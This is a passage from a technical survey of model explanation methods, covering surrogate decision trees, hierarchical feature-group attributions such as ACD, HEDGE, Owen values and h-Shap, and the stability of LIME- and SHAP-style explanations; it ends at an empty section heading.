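Suppose one tree splits the rental table on working day and another splits it on hour, both with linear leaves. Both reproduce all four forecasts exactly. Of the table's six pairs of cells, none are together in both trees and two are apart in both, so the Rand index is only 1/3. Readers would therefore get different explanations of the model from the two surrogates, even though both have perfect fidelity.

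The index tends to rise with the number of regions. Two unrelated partitions score about 0.5 if each has two equal regions, but about 0.87 if each has 14, because most pairs of points then fall in different regions in both trees. Herbinger and colleagues therefore compared only trees with the same number of leaves. MOB and CTree gave more stable partitions in the mixed scenario, and also in the smooth scenario when their trees imitated XGBoost and had relatively few leaves. Their trees also varied less in size in the smooth scenario.

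The researchers recommend SLIM and GUIDE for finding subgroups, and MOB and CTree for smooth interactions. They add that a tree may be the wrong choice for smooth interactions because it needs many splits. An additive model with a few two-feature terms could be easier to read.

### Surrogates that also explain single predictions

A tree with linear leaves can give both local and global explanations. *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) uses this idea. It queries the model at points spread evenly over a box that covers the range of every feature, rather than on real records. The points come from a Sobol sequence, which fills space more regularly than random points do. GLEAMS then splits the box with a variant of MOB, and stops splitting a region when its linear model has an R² above 0.95 or the region has too few points.

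GLEAMS explains a single prediction with the coefficients of its region, so it needs no further queries to the model, whereas LIME generates 5,000 new points for each prediction. The region's boundaries also show where the explanation applies. To measure a feature's global importance, GLEAMS averages the absolute value of its coefficient over all regions, weighted by volume. A feature with a slope of 3 in half the box and −3 in the other half therefore has an importance of 3, although its average slope is zero. Volume is a questionable weight because a large region may contain hardly any real records.

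In tests on three datasets, GLEAMS did well on wine quality, the one with the fewest features. Visani and colleagues measured how well the ranking of the scores matched each feature's effect on the loss within a region. For a neural network on wine quality, the average rank correlation was 0.77 for GLEAMS, 0.53 for SHAP and 0.51 for LIME. On house prices, however, it was −0.19 for GLEAMS and 0.82 for SHAP. The researchers attribute the decline to the larger number of features, which makes the model's surface more complex, and suggest that more query points would help. GLEAMS also assumes that all features are continuous.

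A surrogate tree can also explain a single prediction. LIME fits a linear model to altered copies of an input, and *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) replaces the linear model with a regression tree. The paper's example is a photograph of a dog, divided into 11 segments that can each be visible or hidden. The image classifier gives "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83% for the whole picture. LIME's coefficients for the two most important segments are 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first visible, the probability is already 77%, and revealing the second raises it by just 4 percentage points. A linear model can't represent this overlap, but a tree can split on the first segment and give the second a smaller effect wherever the first is visible.

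Showing or hiding each of 11 segments gives 2,048 versions of the picture, so a deep enough tree could match the classifier on all of them. That tree would be too big to read, so a shallow one is more useful in practice. Sokol and Flach also let each leaf predict the probabilities of several classes. Comparing two paths through the tree then shows which segments to hide to change the prediction from one class to another.

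MAME builds a tree in the opposite direction, from single predictions upwards. Its developers, Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020), start with a LIME explanation for every training record and then gradually merge them. If θᵢ is the list of scores for record i, MAME minimises

Σᵢ Σ_z ψ(xᵢ, z)·(F(z) − zᵀθᵢ)² + Σᵢ αᵢ·|θᵢ| + β·Σ wᵢⱼ·‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖

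The first term is LIME's objective, where z stands for the altered copies of a record and ψ for their weights. The second term keeps each list short. The third makes the explanations more similar for records that the user has linked through the weights wᵢⱼ. When β is zero, every record has its own explanation. As β grows, linked explanations become identical and their records form groups, until a single explanation covers the whole dataset.

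The result is a hierarchy of records, not a partition of the input space by rules, because the groups have no conditions such as "temperature below 15 degrees". A new record gets the explanation of the nearest training record. Groups without conditions are harder to describe, but they can still be meaningful. For a model that predicts pump failures in 2,500 oil wells, an industry expert noticed that two groups contained the same type of pump from different manufacturers.

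A study with 30 data scientists gives some evidence that such groups help people predict a model's outputs. Participants saw explanations for four groups of loan applicants, then estimated the model's predicted probability of repayment for ten new applications. Their mean squared error was 0.033 with MAME, a typical error of 18 percentage points. It was about 0.11, or 33 points, with each of two other methods of summarising LIME explanations. All three methods used four groups, so the study doesn't show whether four explanations work better than one.

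### Trees that imitate a control policy

Some models choose actions, such as where a robot moves next. A surrogate tree for such a model has an additional problem, because its mistakes change the inputs it receives. If the tree learns only from states the original agent visited, one wrong move can take it to a state the agent would never have reached, where it has no examples and is more likely to go wrong again. A tree that errs on 1% of steps has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

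*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) deals with this using an algorithm called DAgger. DAgger lets the tree act for a while, records the states the tree reaches, and labels each one with the action the agent would have taken there. It then adds these examples to the training data and grows the tree again. This requires querying the agent in states it didn't visit, so recordings of the agent are not enough.

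To explain an agent's action, Zhang and colleagues give a language model the decision path from the tree, and the model describes it in words. In one test, simulated rescue robots prioritised exploring rooms over clearing rubble, and their next move was consistent with more than one plan. An expert judged that 18 of 20 explanations based on tree paths identified the strategy correctly. None did when the language model was given sample states and actions instead. Zhang and colleagues infer the agent's intentions from the features on the path. For example, if the path checks only for unexplored rooms, they conclude that the agent is exploring. This inference requires the tree to use the same features as the agent, but a tree can match the agent's actions while using different ones.

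### Compressing an ensemble exactly

An ensemble of trees always has a perfect surrogate tree. The thresholds of all the trees together divide the input space into a finite number of boxes. Each tree's prediction is constant inside a box, so the ensemble's is too. One way to build a single equivalent tree is to attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. The depth of the combined tree is the sum of the individual depths, so ten trees of depth three would give a tree of depth 30 with up to 8¹⁰ leaves, or more than a billion.

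Many of those leaves are unnecessary, because their conditions contradict each other or because neighbouring leaves make the same prediction. Vidal and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, developed an algorithm that finds the smallest tree that makes the same prediction as the ensemble for every possible input. It uses dynamic programming, solving smaller regions of the input space before larger ones. A region where the ensemble's prediction is constant needs only a leaf. For any other region, the algorithm tries every threshold that divides it and picks the one that minimises the depth of the deeper side. The region's minimum depth is one more than that. The same regions come up repeatedly, so reusing their results saves a lot of work.

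The problem is still NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids very long running times in the worst case. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that the running time eventually grows exponentially with the number of features. It also notes that the simple bound on depth is tight, so for some ensembles no equivalent tree is shallower than the sum of the individual trees' depths. Vidal and Schiffer offer a faster version that guarantees identical predictions but not the smallest tree.

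Even after a surrogate tree has been built, deciding whether it is equivalent to the ensemble it imitates is NP-hard. Two single trees can be compared in polynomial time by going through every pair of overlapping leaves.

Vidal and Ferry describe a compromise by Emine and colleagues, who keep some of the ensemble's trees and give them new weights. Their algorithm searches for an input that the smaller ensemble classifies differently from the original, adds the constraint that the two must agree on that input, and repeats until no such input exists. This preserves every prediction, but the result is still an ensemble and may be hard to read. Two 2026 studies make the ensemble even smaller by requiring identical predictions only for plausible inputs.

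### Twelve ways to imitate a random forest

Most surrogates are approximate. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison of surrogates so far, applied 12 methods to forests of 500 trees. It used 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, and 67 real datasets, 28 with numerical outcomes and 39 with categorical ones.

Six of the methods were fitted directly to the forest's predictions: linear regression, CART, SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree. MOB and CTree had constant leaves this time, so their results are not comparable with those from 2023. Two other methods look for a representative tree. MRT selects the tree in the forest that is most similar to the others in the variables it splits on, while ART grows a new tree to be as similar as possible to the forest. The remaining four produce if-then rules. inTrees takes its rules from the forest's trees,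 while SIRUS, node harvest and RuleFit learn theirs from the forest's predictions.

Most of the trees could have no more than about ten leaves, because each leaf had to contain at least 10% of the training records. No method was best at everything:

| Criterion | Numerical outcomes | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions closest to the forest's | SLIM | inTrees |
| Variables closest to the forest's | MRT | MRT |
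| Fewest splits or conditions | ART | ART |
| Best predictions of real outcomes | SLIM | inTrees |

SLIM matched the forest's predictions most closely on 23 of the 28 datasets with numerical outcomes. Linear regression was among the best three methods on 14 of the 28 but beat SLIM on only three. Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend linear regression where it comes close to SLIM, because one set of coefficients is easier to interpret than several. The classification tests did not include SLIM, GUIDE, MOB, SIRUS, node harvest or linear regression, mostly because the available software handles only numerical outcomes.

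The methods that matched the forest's predictions often used different variables from the forest. In a simulation where the outcome was an exclusive-or of two features among 20, RuleFit matched the predictions best but used variables unlike the forest's. Linear regression showed the same mismatch in the simulations with linear effects. In two simulations with numerical outcomes, one with subgroups and one with exponential effects, MRT matched the forest's variables best and its predictions worst. MRT is also hard to read because it used 671 splits in the exponential simulation, whereas ART used three or four in the simulations with numerical outcomes.

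The measure of similarity in variables records whether a method uses a variable, but not how much the variable affects the predictions. For SLIM and GUIDE, it counts the variables in the splits but not those in the linear models in the leaves.

The simulations also showed which methods used variables that have no effect on the outcome. In the exponential simulation, eight of the 100 variables mattered. Node harvest typically used seven of the eight and none of the other 92, while MRT used all 100. The researchers consider this an advantage of node harvest, which is reasonable if the goal is to learn about the data. But MRT is one of the forest's own trees, so the forest does split on irrelevant variables. An explanation that omits them makes the forest seem better at ignoring irrelevant variables than it is, though their combined effect on its predictions may be small.

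The rankings show which method came closest but not how close it came. Node harvest failed completely on 15 of the 28 datasets with numerical outcomes, and ART and RuleFit each failed on two. The study neither tuned the methods to individual datasets nor measured how stable the explanations were. SLIM's short trees also look simpler than they are, because the count excludes the coefficients in their leaves.

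### Equal predictions and equal reasons

A surrogate tree can split on the wrong feature even when the right one is available. Suppose a model returns 100 when X₁ = 1 and 0 when X₁ = 0, and does not use X₂. The two values of X₁ are equally common, and X₂ equals X₁ in 995 of every 1,000 records.

An analyst grows a surrogate tree from 100 records. The probability that X₁ and X₂ are identical in all of them is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. If they are, a split on either feature fits perfectly, and the order of the columns or a random draw determines which one the tree uses. A tree that splits on X₂ attributes every prediction to a feature the model ignores, and it will be wrong on five of every 1,000 new records. The mean squared error is then 50 and the variance of the model's predictions is 2,500, so R² is 0.98, an excellent fidelity score.

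Shuffling the X₂ column and querying the model again can expose the error. The model's predictions stay the same, but the tree is now wrong half the time, and R² falls to −1. Growing the tree on recombined records would prevent the mistake. If all four combinations of X₁ and X₂ are equally common, a split on X₁ has an R² of 1 and a split on X₂ has an R² of 0. GLEAMS has this advantage because it spreads its query points evenly. The drawback, as with marginal masking, is that the tree also has to fit the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, which can take many more splits.

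High fidelity is good evidence that the surrogate will usually predict what the model does on records like those in the test. Someone who only needs to anticipate the model's output can rely on the surrogate, as long as it doesn't fail in some group despite high average fidelity. In the example, the tree is off by 100 points whenever X₁ and X₂ differ. If those records all came from one hospital, the surrogate would be useless there despite its R² of 0.98, so it is worth measuring fidelity separately in each group that matters.

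A tree with low fidelity can't be a correct account of the model, since its predictions differ from the model's, but high fidelity doesn't show that the account is correct. Mairhöfer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their results, and advise against reading a surrogate's decisions as the forest's just because the two make matching predictions.

If a surrogate tree is exact, meaning that it agrees with the model on every possible input, including combinations that never occur, then a feature that doesn't affect the model's predictions, such as X₂, doesn't affect the tree's either, and a tree of minimum size would not split on it. This is not guaranteed if the tree only has to match the model on plausible inputs, because X₂ can then replace X₁ again. Exact agreement also doesn't determine the order of the splits. The rental table has one exact tree that starts with working day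 and another that starts with hour, and neither order has to correspond to any step in the model's computation.

The distinction matters most when a surrogate serves as evidence about a sensitive feature. A lender's model may use gender even if a high-fidelity surrogate doesn't, because the tree could have split on a correlated feature such as occupation. Gender may also appear in the tree only as a proxy for another feature that the model uses. A more direct test is to change only the recorded gender in a set of applications and see whether the model's decisions change.

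## Hierarchies of feature groups for a single prediction

The trees described so far sort records into regions. The other kind of hierarchy scores groups of features within one input. It suits text and images, where a single word or pixel often means little without its neighbours.

### Why single words and pixels are not enough

Suppose a sentiment model outputs +1 for "good", 0 for "not", −1 for "not good" and 0 for an empty text. The Shapley value averages what each word adds over the two possible orders. "Good" adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes after "not", so it scores 0. "Not" adds nothing if it comes first and subtracts 2 if it comes second, so it scores −1. The scores sum to the prediction, but they don't show that "good" is positive on its own, that "not" is neutral on its own, and that "not" reverses the sentiment of "good". Instead, they suggest that "good" has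 no effect and that "not" is a negative word.

Other ways of counting the interaction don't help. The pure effects are +1 for "good" and 0 for "not", which don't indicate that the prediction is negative. The full effects are −1 and −2, which make both words look negative. A small tree avoids the problem by showing all three outputs: 0 for "not", +1 for "good" and −1 for the phrase.

Images are hard to explain pixel by pixel because they have so many pixels and each matters so little. Even a 10 by 10 image has 2¹⁰⁰ sets of pixels, so computing exact Shapley values at a billion model calls per second would take about 40 trillion years. Approximations are faster but can produce maps that are useless to a viewer. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, tried two common SHAP approximations on images of more than a million pixels. The resulting maps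 looked empty because the scores were assigned to single pixels, which were too small to see.

### Building the tree upwards

Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), from Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, starts with single words and grows them into phrases:

1. Score every word.
2. Take the group with the highest priority, along with any others close behind it, and add them to the tree. At the start, a word's priority is its score.
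3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word to form new candidates.
4. Give each candidate a priority equal to its score minus the score of the group it grew from.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the tree covers the sentence.

The priority in step 4 is only a rough measure of interaction. If the model just added up a score for each word, the priority would equal the new word's own score, so a word with a strong score can join a group without interacting with it.

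The scores come from contextual decomposition, which works inside a neural network instead of masking its input. At every layer, it divides each number into a part due to the chosen group and a part due to everything else. It applies the layer's weights to each part separately and splits the constant term between them in proportion to their sizes. At a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it passes the group's part through alone and assigns the rest of the ReLU's output to the other part. The group's part of the final output is its score, and computing it takes about as long as one prediction.

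These scores depend on how the network computes its output as well as on what the output is. Let g and n be 1 when "good" and "not" are present and 0 otherwise. Two small networks both reproduce the four outputs above:

- Network A: g − 2·ReLU(g + n − 1)
- Network B: ReLU(g − n) − ReLU(g + n − 1)

For "not good", each word contributes 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 to g + n − 1, because the constant is split equally between them. In network A, "good" therefore scores 1 − 2·(1/2) = 0 and "not" scores −1. In network B, they score 1/2 and −1/2. "Good" does not get its stand-alone score of +1 in either network, because contextual decomposition scores a word within its sentence. An ACD tree can therefore fail to show a reversal that masking would reveal.

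The trees have still provided useful clues about real networks. A recurrent network wrongly rated one film review as positive. The tree showed that the network had correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase about an ordinary film as negative, and that the error appeared only when the two phrases were merged. Singh and colleagues also found that both the puck and the hockey player's skates contributed to an image classifier's prediction of "puck".

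### Building the tree downwards

HEDGE, which Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, introduced, starts with the whole text and cuts it where the interaction is weakest. For two neighbouring spans A and B, the interaction is

v(S ∪ A ∪ B) − v(S ∪ A) − v(S ∪ B) + v(S)

averaged over sets S of nearby spans, with v the model's probability for the class it predicted. HEDGE masks words by replacing them with a padding symbol, so it needs only the model's outputs. At each step it tries every possible cut in every current span and makes the one with the lowest interaction.

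In the phrase "not good overall", the word "overall" has no effect. The predicted class is negative, so we flip the signs of the scores and use them in place of probabilities. "Not good" then has a score of 1 and "good" has a score of −1. Cutting after "not" breaks an interaction of 1 − 0 − (−1) + 0 = 2, while cutting after "good" breaks one of 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. HEDGE therefore splits off "overall" first and keeps "not good" together until the last step.

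HEDGE scores a span by giving the model only that span and subtracting the highest output for any other class from the output for the predicted class. This keeps the score of "good" positive, which contextual decomposition does not do in the two networks above.

Chen and colleagues argue that cutting works better than merging because merging must start by estimating interactions among many small pieces, and its early errors carry into every later group. Their direct evidence is one example sentence, "a waste of good performance". Merging joined "waste" and "good" only at the top of the tree, while cutting kept "waste of good" together.

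Both methods form groups only from adjacent words, so in "not, in the end, very good" neither can group "not" with "good" without including the words between them. HEDGE also ignores interactions with distant spans to limit the number of model calls, a weakness that *PE* (2024), a later method for text hierarchies, points out.

### Whether phrase trees help readers

The evidence that people benefit from these trees is limited. Singh and colleagues showed 11 graduate students explanations of two models and asked which model was more accurate. The less accurate model was a copy of the other with some weights scrambled, which lowered its accuracy on film reviews from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each student made 36 comparisons across three datasets and four explanation methods.

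On the reviews, only ACD and contextual decomposition without a tree beat chance. The difference between those two was not significant, so the tree may have added nothing. On photographs, only ACD beat chance, but its lead over the other methods was not significant either, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.15. The students also ranked the methods by how much they inspired trust in the model. ACD ranked significantly higher than the others on both reviews and photographs, but trust, like plausibility, doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful.

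To evaluate HEDGE, nine online annotators saw the highest-scoring word or phrase, cut to at most five words, from each of 100 film reviews and guessed the model's prediction.

| Method | Share of guesses that matched the model |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Leaving out one word at a time | 0.82 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.78 |
| ACD | 0.68 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.56 |

HEDGE's lead over LIME is only about four reviews, too few to show that phrases help more than single words. The model in this test was a recurrent network. With BERT, a more accurate language model, HEDGE's share fell to 0.75, so its phrases were less informative for BERT.

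HEDGE also did best when Chen and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring words and measured the fall in the model's confidence. That test used only the single-word scores at the bottom of the tree, so they tested the phrases separately by scattering the words of the highest-scoring phrase across the sentence. With HEDGE's phrases, the recurrent network's confidence fell by 0.020 on short reviews and 0.050 on long ones, compared with 0.015 and 0.038 with ACD's. BERT's confidence fell by 0.124 and 0.103 with HEDGE's phrases, which suggests that BERT depends much more than the recurrent network on how words combine.

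### Sharing credit between groups and within them

Phrase scores don't sum to the prediction because each phrase overlaps with the words inside it. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen published in 1977, uses a hierarchy to give single features scores that do sum to the prediction. It first splits the prediction among the groups using the Shapley rule, treating each group as one player. It then splits each group's share among its members using the same rule.

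Suppose the output is 1 when features a, b and c are all present, and 0 otherwise. We reveal the features in random order, and the last one gets the credit. With no groups, each feature comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. The Owen value allows only orders that keep group members together. With the groups {a, b} and {c}, the allowed orders are abc, bac, cab and cba. Feature c comes last in two of the four, while a and b each come last in one, so a and b get 1/4 each and c gets 1/2. If we group a with c instead, b gets the 1/2. Changing the hierarchy therefore changes the scores, even though the model and input stay the same.

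In general, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ Σ [h! (m − h − 1)! / m!] · [s! (t − s − 1)! / t!] · [v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S)]

The first sum is over sets of h groups other than i's, and Q is the set of all features in those groups. The second sum is over sets S of s other features from i's group. There are m groups, and i's group has t features.

Owen showed that five properties determine this rule. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (Shan, He and Zhou, 2025) lists them as efficiency, additivity, the null player (or dummy) property, symmetry within groups, and symmetry between groups. Symmetry between groups explains the 1/2, since the two groups contribute equally and so get equal shares, however many features each contains.

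The Owen value can differ from the Shapley value only when three or more features interact, because an interaction between two features is split equally under every grouping. The Owen value still gives "good" 0 and "not" −1, so it cannot replace a phrase score.

Groups can also make scores less dependent on unrealistic inputs. In the bicycle-hire data, we might put weekday, holiday and working day in one calendar group. The group's total then depends only on forecasts where all three come from the same record, so it never uses a Sunday marked as a working day. SHAP's documentation recommends grouping correlated features for this reason. But dividing the credit within the group still uses such impossible records.

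### Fewer calls to the model

SHAP's partition explainer computes Owen values on a tree in which each group splits into two. To divide a group's credit between its subgroups T₁ and T₂ when the features in Q are already present, it calculates v(Q ∪ T₁) and v(Q ∪ T₂). The credit for T₁ is the average of what it adds to Q and what it adds to Q ∪ T₂. The explainer then splits T₁ twice, once with T₂ present and once without, and does the same for T₂.

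Each split creates four smaller problems, and each problem takes two new calls. A balanced tree therefore needs 2 calls for one level of splits, 10 for two and 42 for three, plus two initial calls for the complete input and the fully masked input.

| Features | Calls for Shapley values | Calls for Owen values |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 8 | 256 | 44 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 172 |
| 1,024 | about 10³⁰⁸ | 699,052 |

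The number of model calls grows with the square of the number of features instead of doubling with each added feature. An image of 224 by 224 pixels would still need about 1.7 billion calls, which is too many. In practice the user sets a limit, often between 100 and 1,000 calls, and the explainer uses these calls on the groups that seem most important. When it reaches the limit, the explainer divides each unsplit group's credit equally among its pixels.

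### Discarding parts of an image early

Teneggi and colleagues' Hierarchical Shap (h-Shap) saves more calls by dropping regions that score zero. It divides an image into quadrants and calculates their Shapley values, which takes 16 calls. It then repeats this inside each quadrant that scores above a threshold, with the rest of the image masked, until the patches reach a minimum size. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with one relevant patch of 8 by 8 pixels, the search takes seven rounds, or 112 calls. A complete Owen calculation on all 16,384 patches would take about 179 million calls.

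This shortcut requires the model to output 1 whenever at least one relevant region is visible, and 0 otherwise. A detector of infected blood cells works roughly like this, because one infected cell is enough for a positive result. Under this assumption, a quadrant with a score of zero contains nothing relevant. All the relevant patches also have equal Shapley values, so h-Shap only has to find them.

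The assumption fails when a patch is too small to recognise. On the blood images, h-Shap's map broke down when the patches shrank to 5 by 5 pixels, because the model could not identify an infected cell from a piece that small. An object that straddles two quadrants causes a similar problem if the model cannot recognise it from either half alone. Both quadrants get positive scores at first, but in the next round the method tests each without the other, and the model's output stays at 0. Teneggi and colleagues suggest shifting the grid several times and averaging the results.

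h-Shap was tested on artificial images containing crosses, blood smears with malaria parasites, and street scenes with green traffic lights. It marked the right areas more accurately than the other Shapley-based methods and ran 10 to 100 times faster than they did. All three tasks suit h-Shap's assumption, since a single cross, parasite or green light determines the answer.

h-Shap did less well on ordinary photographs. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, measured how well each explanation's highlighted area matched the object by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. h-Shap scored 0.22, below the 0.28 of standard SHAP, but took half a second per image instead of nearly four.

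### Trees that follow the image

The usual partition explainer for images halves each rectangle along its longer side, so its groups cut across objects. Recent work tries to build better groups. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, start from single pixels and repeatedly merge the two neighbouring regions with the lowest value of

(colour range)² · area · √perimeter

calculated for the merged region. This favours compact regions of uniform colour. ShapBPT then works down the resulting tree with the Owen recursion, and splits the region with the largest total score first.

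One test of ShapBPT used an artificial model whose output was the share of the object's pixels that were visible. This model is linear, so the exact scores are the same under every hierarchy, and any difference between methods comes from how well they use a limited number of model calls. ShapBPT did better than the rectangular grid at 100, 500 and 1,000 calls. Its tree follows the object's outline, so it needs fewer splits to separate the object from the background.

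Across seven experiments, which covered image classifiers, an object detector and a system for finding defects in hazelnuts, ShapBPT's highlights generally overlapped best with the marked objects. For trained models, this overlap is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a tree built from colour boundaries tends to produce object-shaped highlights even if the model relies on something else. For example, a faithful explanation of the model that used skates to recognise a puck would overlap poorly with the puck.

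Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to rank four explanations for each of four images by how helpful they were.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Rectangular grid | 6% | 3.24 |

Grad-CAM uses the network's internal activations and gradients. ShapBPT was clearly ahead only of the grid, since its leads over Grad-CAM and LIME had p-values of 0.08 and 0.09. The students said they liked its crisp, uncluttered maps. Nobody tested whether they understood the model better.

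Zhou and colleagues' O-Shap also uses the model's output to form its groups. It first divides the image along detected edges, then merges neighbouring segments if the model gives similar outputs for each one shown alone. Its overlap score of 0.34 was the best of the seven methods compared, but it did worse than standard SHAP at matching the boxes drawn around objects (0.47 against 0.61).

Zhou and colleagues prove that if the model recognises an object in one segment, it will also recognise it in the larger group. The proof assumes that the output for a group is roughly the average of the outputs for its parts. "Not good" violates this assumption, since its parts score 0 and +1 but the whole scores −1. The guarantee therefore fails for strong interactions, which are the main reason to use groups. ACD and HEDGE group features that interact, whereas O-Shap groups features that have similar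 effects alone.

### Sentences as groups in long prompts

Group size also matters for language models, because a prompt can contain thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) scores both single tokens and whole sentences. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) focuses on sentences, citing a user study by Slobodkin and colleagues which suggests that sentences suit readers best.

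*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores a sentence by combining the scores of its tokens, but notes that methods based on masking can hide whole sentences instead. The two approaches can give different scores. Suppose tokens a and b are in one sentence, token c is in another, and the answer requires all three. Adding up the tokens' Shapley values gives the sentences 2/3 and 1/3, while treating each sentence as one feature gives them 1/2 each.

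*FrugalPrompt* (2025) scores the tokens of each sentence separately and then joins the lists of scores, because its scoring model accepts at most 512 tokens. The scores therefore ignore any interaction between sentences. If "Just kidding" follows "The food was good", it can't affect the score of "good".

The best unit also depends on the scoring method. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces which earlier parts of a conversation led to an AI agent's later actions, and compares words with sentences on 20 conversations. When the scores came from the model's average attention, using sentences instead of words raised the F1 score for identifying the correct links by 0.16 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. When the scores came from repeatedly sampling parts of the context, words gave finer control over what each sample contained.

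These methods fix the size of their units in advance. A search like h-Shap's could instead start with chapters and look inside only those that matter. This would work for a fact that appears in several places, since any one of them is enough for the answer. It could fail on a question that needs one fact from the first chapter and another from the last, because the model couldn't answer from either chapter with the other hidden. The Owen recursion would handle this case because it also tests each chapter with the others present, but it would need more model calls.

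## Why explanations change between runs and retrained models

Many of the methods described so far use random sampling instead of an exact calculation, so two runs can give different explanations of the same prediction. Explanations also change when the input, the data or the model changes. Some of these changes are errors, while others reflect real differences in how the model behaves.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a changed explanation means |
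|---|---|---|
| The explainer's random draws | Model, input and data | An error |
| The input, slightly | Model and data | Correct if the model behaves differently at the new input |
| The explainer's background data | Model and input | An error if only the sample is new, correct if the population is different |
| The model, through retraining | Usually the input | Correct if the new model works differently |

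New training data counts as retraining, because it affects the explanation by changing the model.

### Random sampling in LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME fits a linear model to randomly altered copies of the input, so a new random seed produces new copies and new scores. Suppose LIME explains the four-feature example F(x) = 3·X₁·X₂ + X₃ + 2·X₄ at the input (1, 1, 1, 2), switching each feature to 0 with probability one half and weighting every copy equally. With unlimited copies, the scores are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 4. The linear model can't represent the interaction between X₁ and X₂, so its prediction for every copy is 0.75 too high or too low. With n random copies, these errors don't cancel exactly, and each score has a standard error of about 1.5/√n, which is 0.15 for 100 copies and 0.02 for 5,000.

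Even X₃, which doesn't interact with anything, gets a noisy score. If the model were a plain sum of effects, LIME without a penalty would return the same scores for every seed, because the linear model would fit any set of copies exactly. The interaction therefore causes both the low fidelity and the sampling noise here. More copies reduce only the noise. With 5,000 copies, the scores barely change between seeds, but the linear model still misses every prediction by 0.75. X₁ and X₂ should both score 1.5, so even with more copies, chance decides which one ranks higher.

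KernelSHAP's explanations vary with the sets of features it samples and the background records it uses to fill in missing values. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured how much the background records matter. They trained one neural network on a breast cancer dataset with 569 records and 30 features, then ran KernelSHAP 20 times with different samples of 50 background records. They called a pair of features unstable if its order changed in more than 10% of cases. Of the 435 pairs, 11% were unstable. With 200 background records, the share fell to 4%. When they instead retrained the network 20 times, the share was 87%, so sampling explains only a small part of the changes a user would see after retraining.

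### Replacing LIME's linear model with a tree

If a poor fit causes some of the noise, a surrogate that fits better might reduce it. *Tilia* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) replaces LIME's linear model with a shallow regression tree. Cross-validation sets the tree's depth between 2 and 10, and each feature's score is how much its splits reduce the tree's error.

The new surrogate improved fidelity. Li and colleagues explained random forests on eight datasets and compared the results class by class. The surrogate's R² on the altered copies was higher than LIME's in all 21 comparisons, by 0.32 on average. For one class of the iris dataset, it was 0.99, compared with 0.17 for LIME.

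The evidence on stability is much weaker. Li and colleagues measured it by sorting the scores into five levels and computing the Jaccard distance between runs, which is 0 when two explanations are the same and 1 when they have nothing in common. Tilia reduced this distance in only 11 of 20 comparisons, and the average fell from 0.24 to 0.22. It did better on the three datasets with 100 or more features. On the ionosphere dataset, which has 34 features, the distance rose from 0.28 to 0.41.

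Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect stable trees. A split stays the same under a new sample if its lead over the best alternative is larger than the change the sample causes. This is true, but it doesn't guarantee stability when two splits are nearly tied. Li and colleagues contrast the stability of trees with the fragility of linear regression when features are collinear. But standard LIME alters each feature independently, so the features in its altered copies should rarely be collinear.

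Tilia's scores also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, while LIME's do. Tilia's scores are based on the reduction in a tree's error, which is never negative. Tilia makes all the scores positive for the predicted class and negative for the other classes, so a feature that counts against the predicted class still gets a positive score.

In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) took this approach further with neural decision trees. These start as ordinary trees, but each yes-or-no split is replaced with a smooth transition, and all the splits are then adjusted together by gradient descent. They used these trees to explain a neural network on eight datasets and measured stability as the cosine similarity between the scores from repeated runs, where 1 means the features have the same relative scores every time. The table shows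 results for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had higher fidelity than the linear model on seven of the eight datasets and lower stability on all eight. Most of the decreases in stability were small, but a cosine similarity of 0.816 is an angle of about 35 degrees between two lists of scores, compared with 11 degrees for 0.980.

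Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute the lower stability to the neural tree's greater flexibility, and suggest that the extra variation could help someone find a more faithful explanation. This is hard to accept for a user who runs the method once, because the model and the input are fixed and the user can't tell from the output whether the run was good. However, they are right that near-perfect stability can result from an inflexible surrogate. In the extreme case, a method that returned the same scores for every model would be perfectly stable but useless for explaining any of them.

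### Small changes to the input

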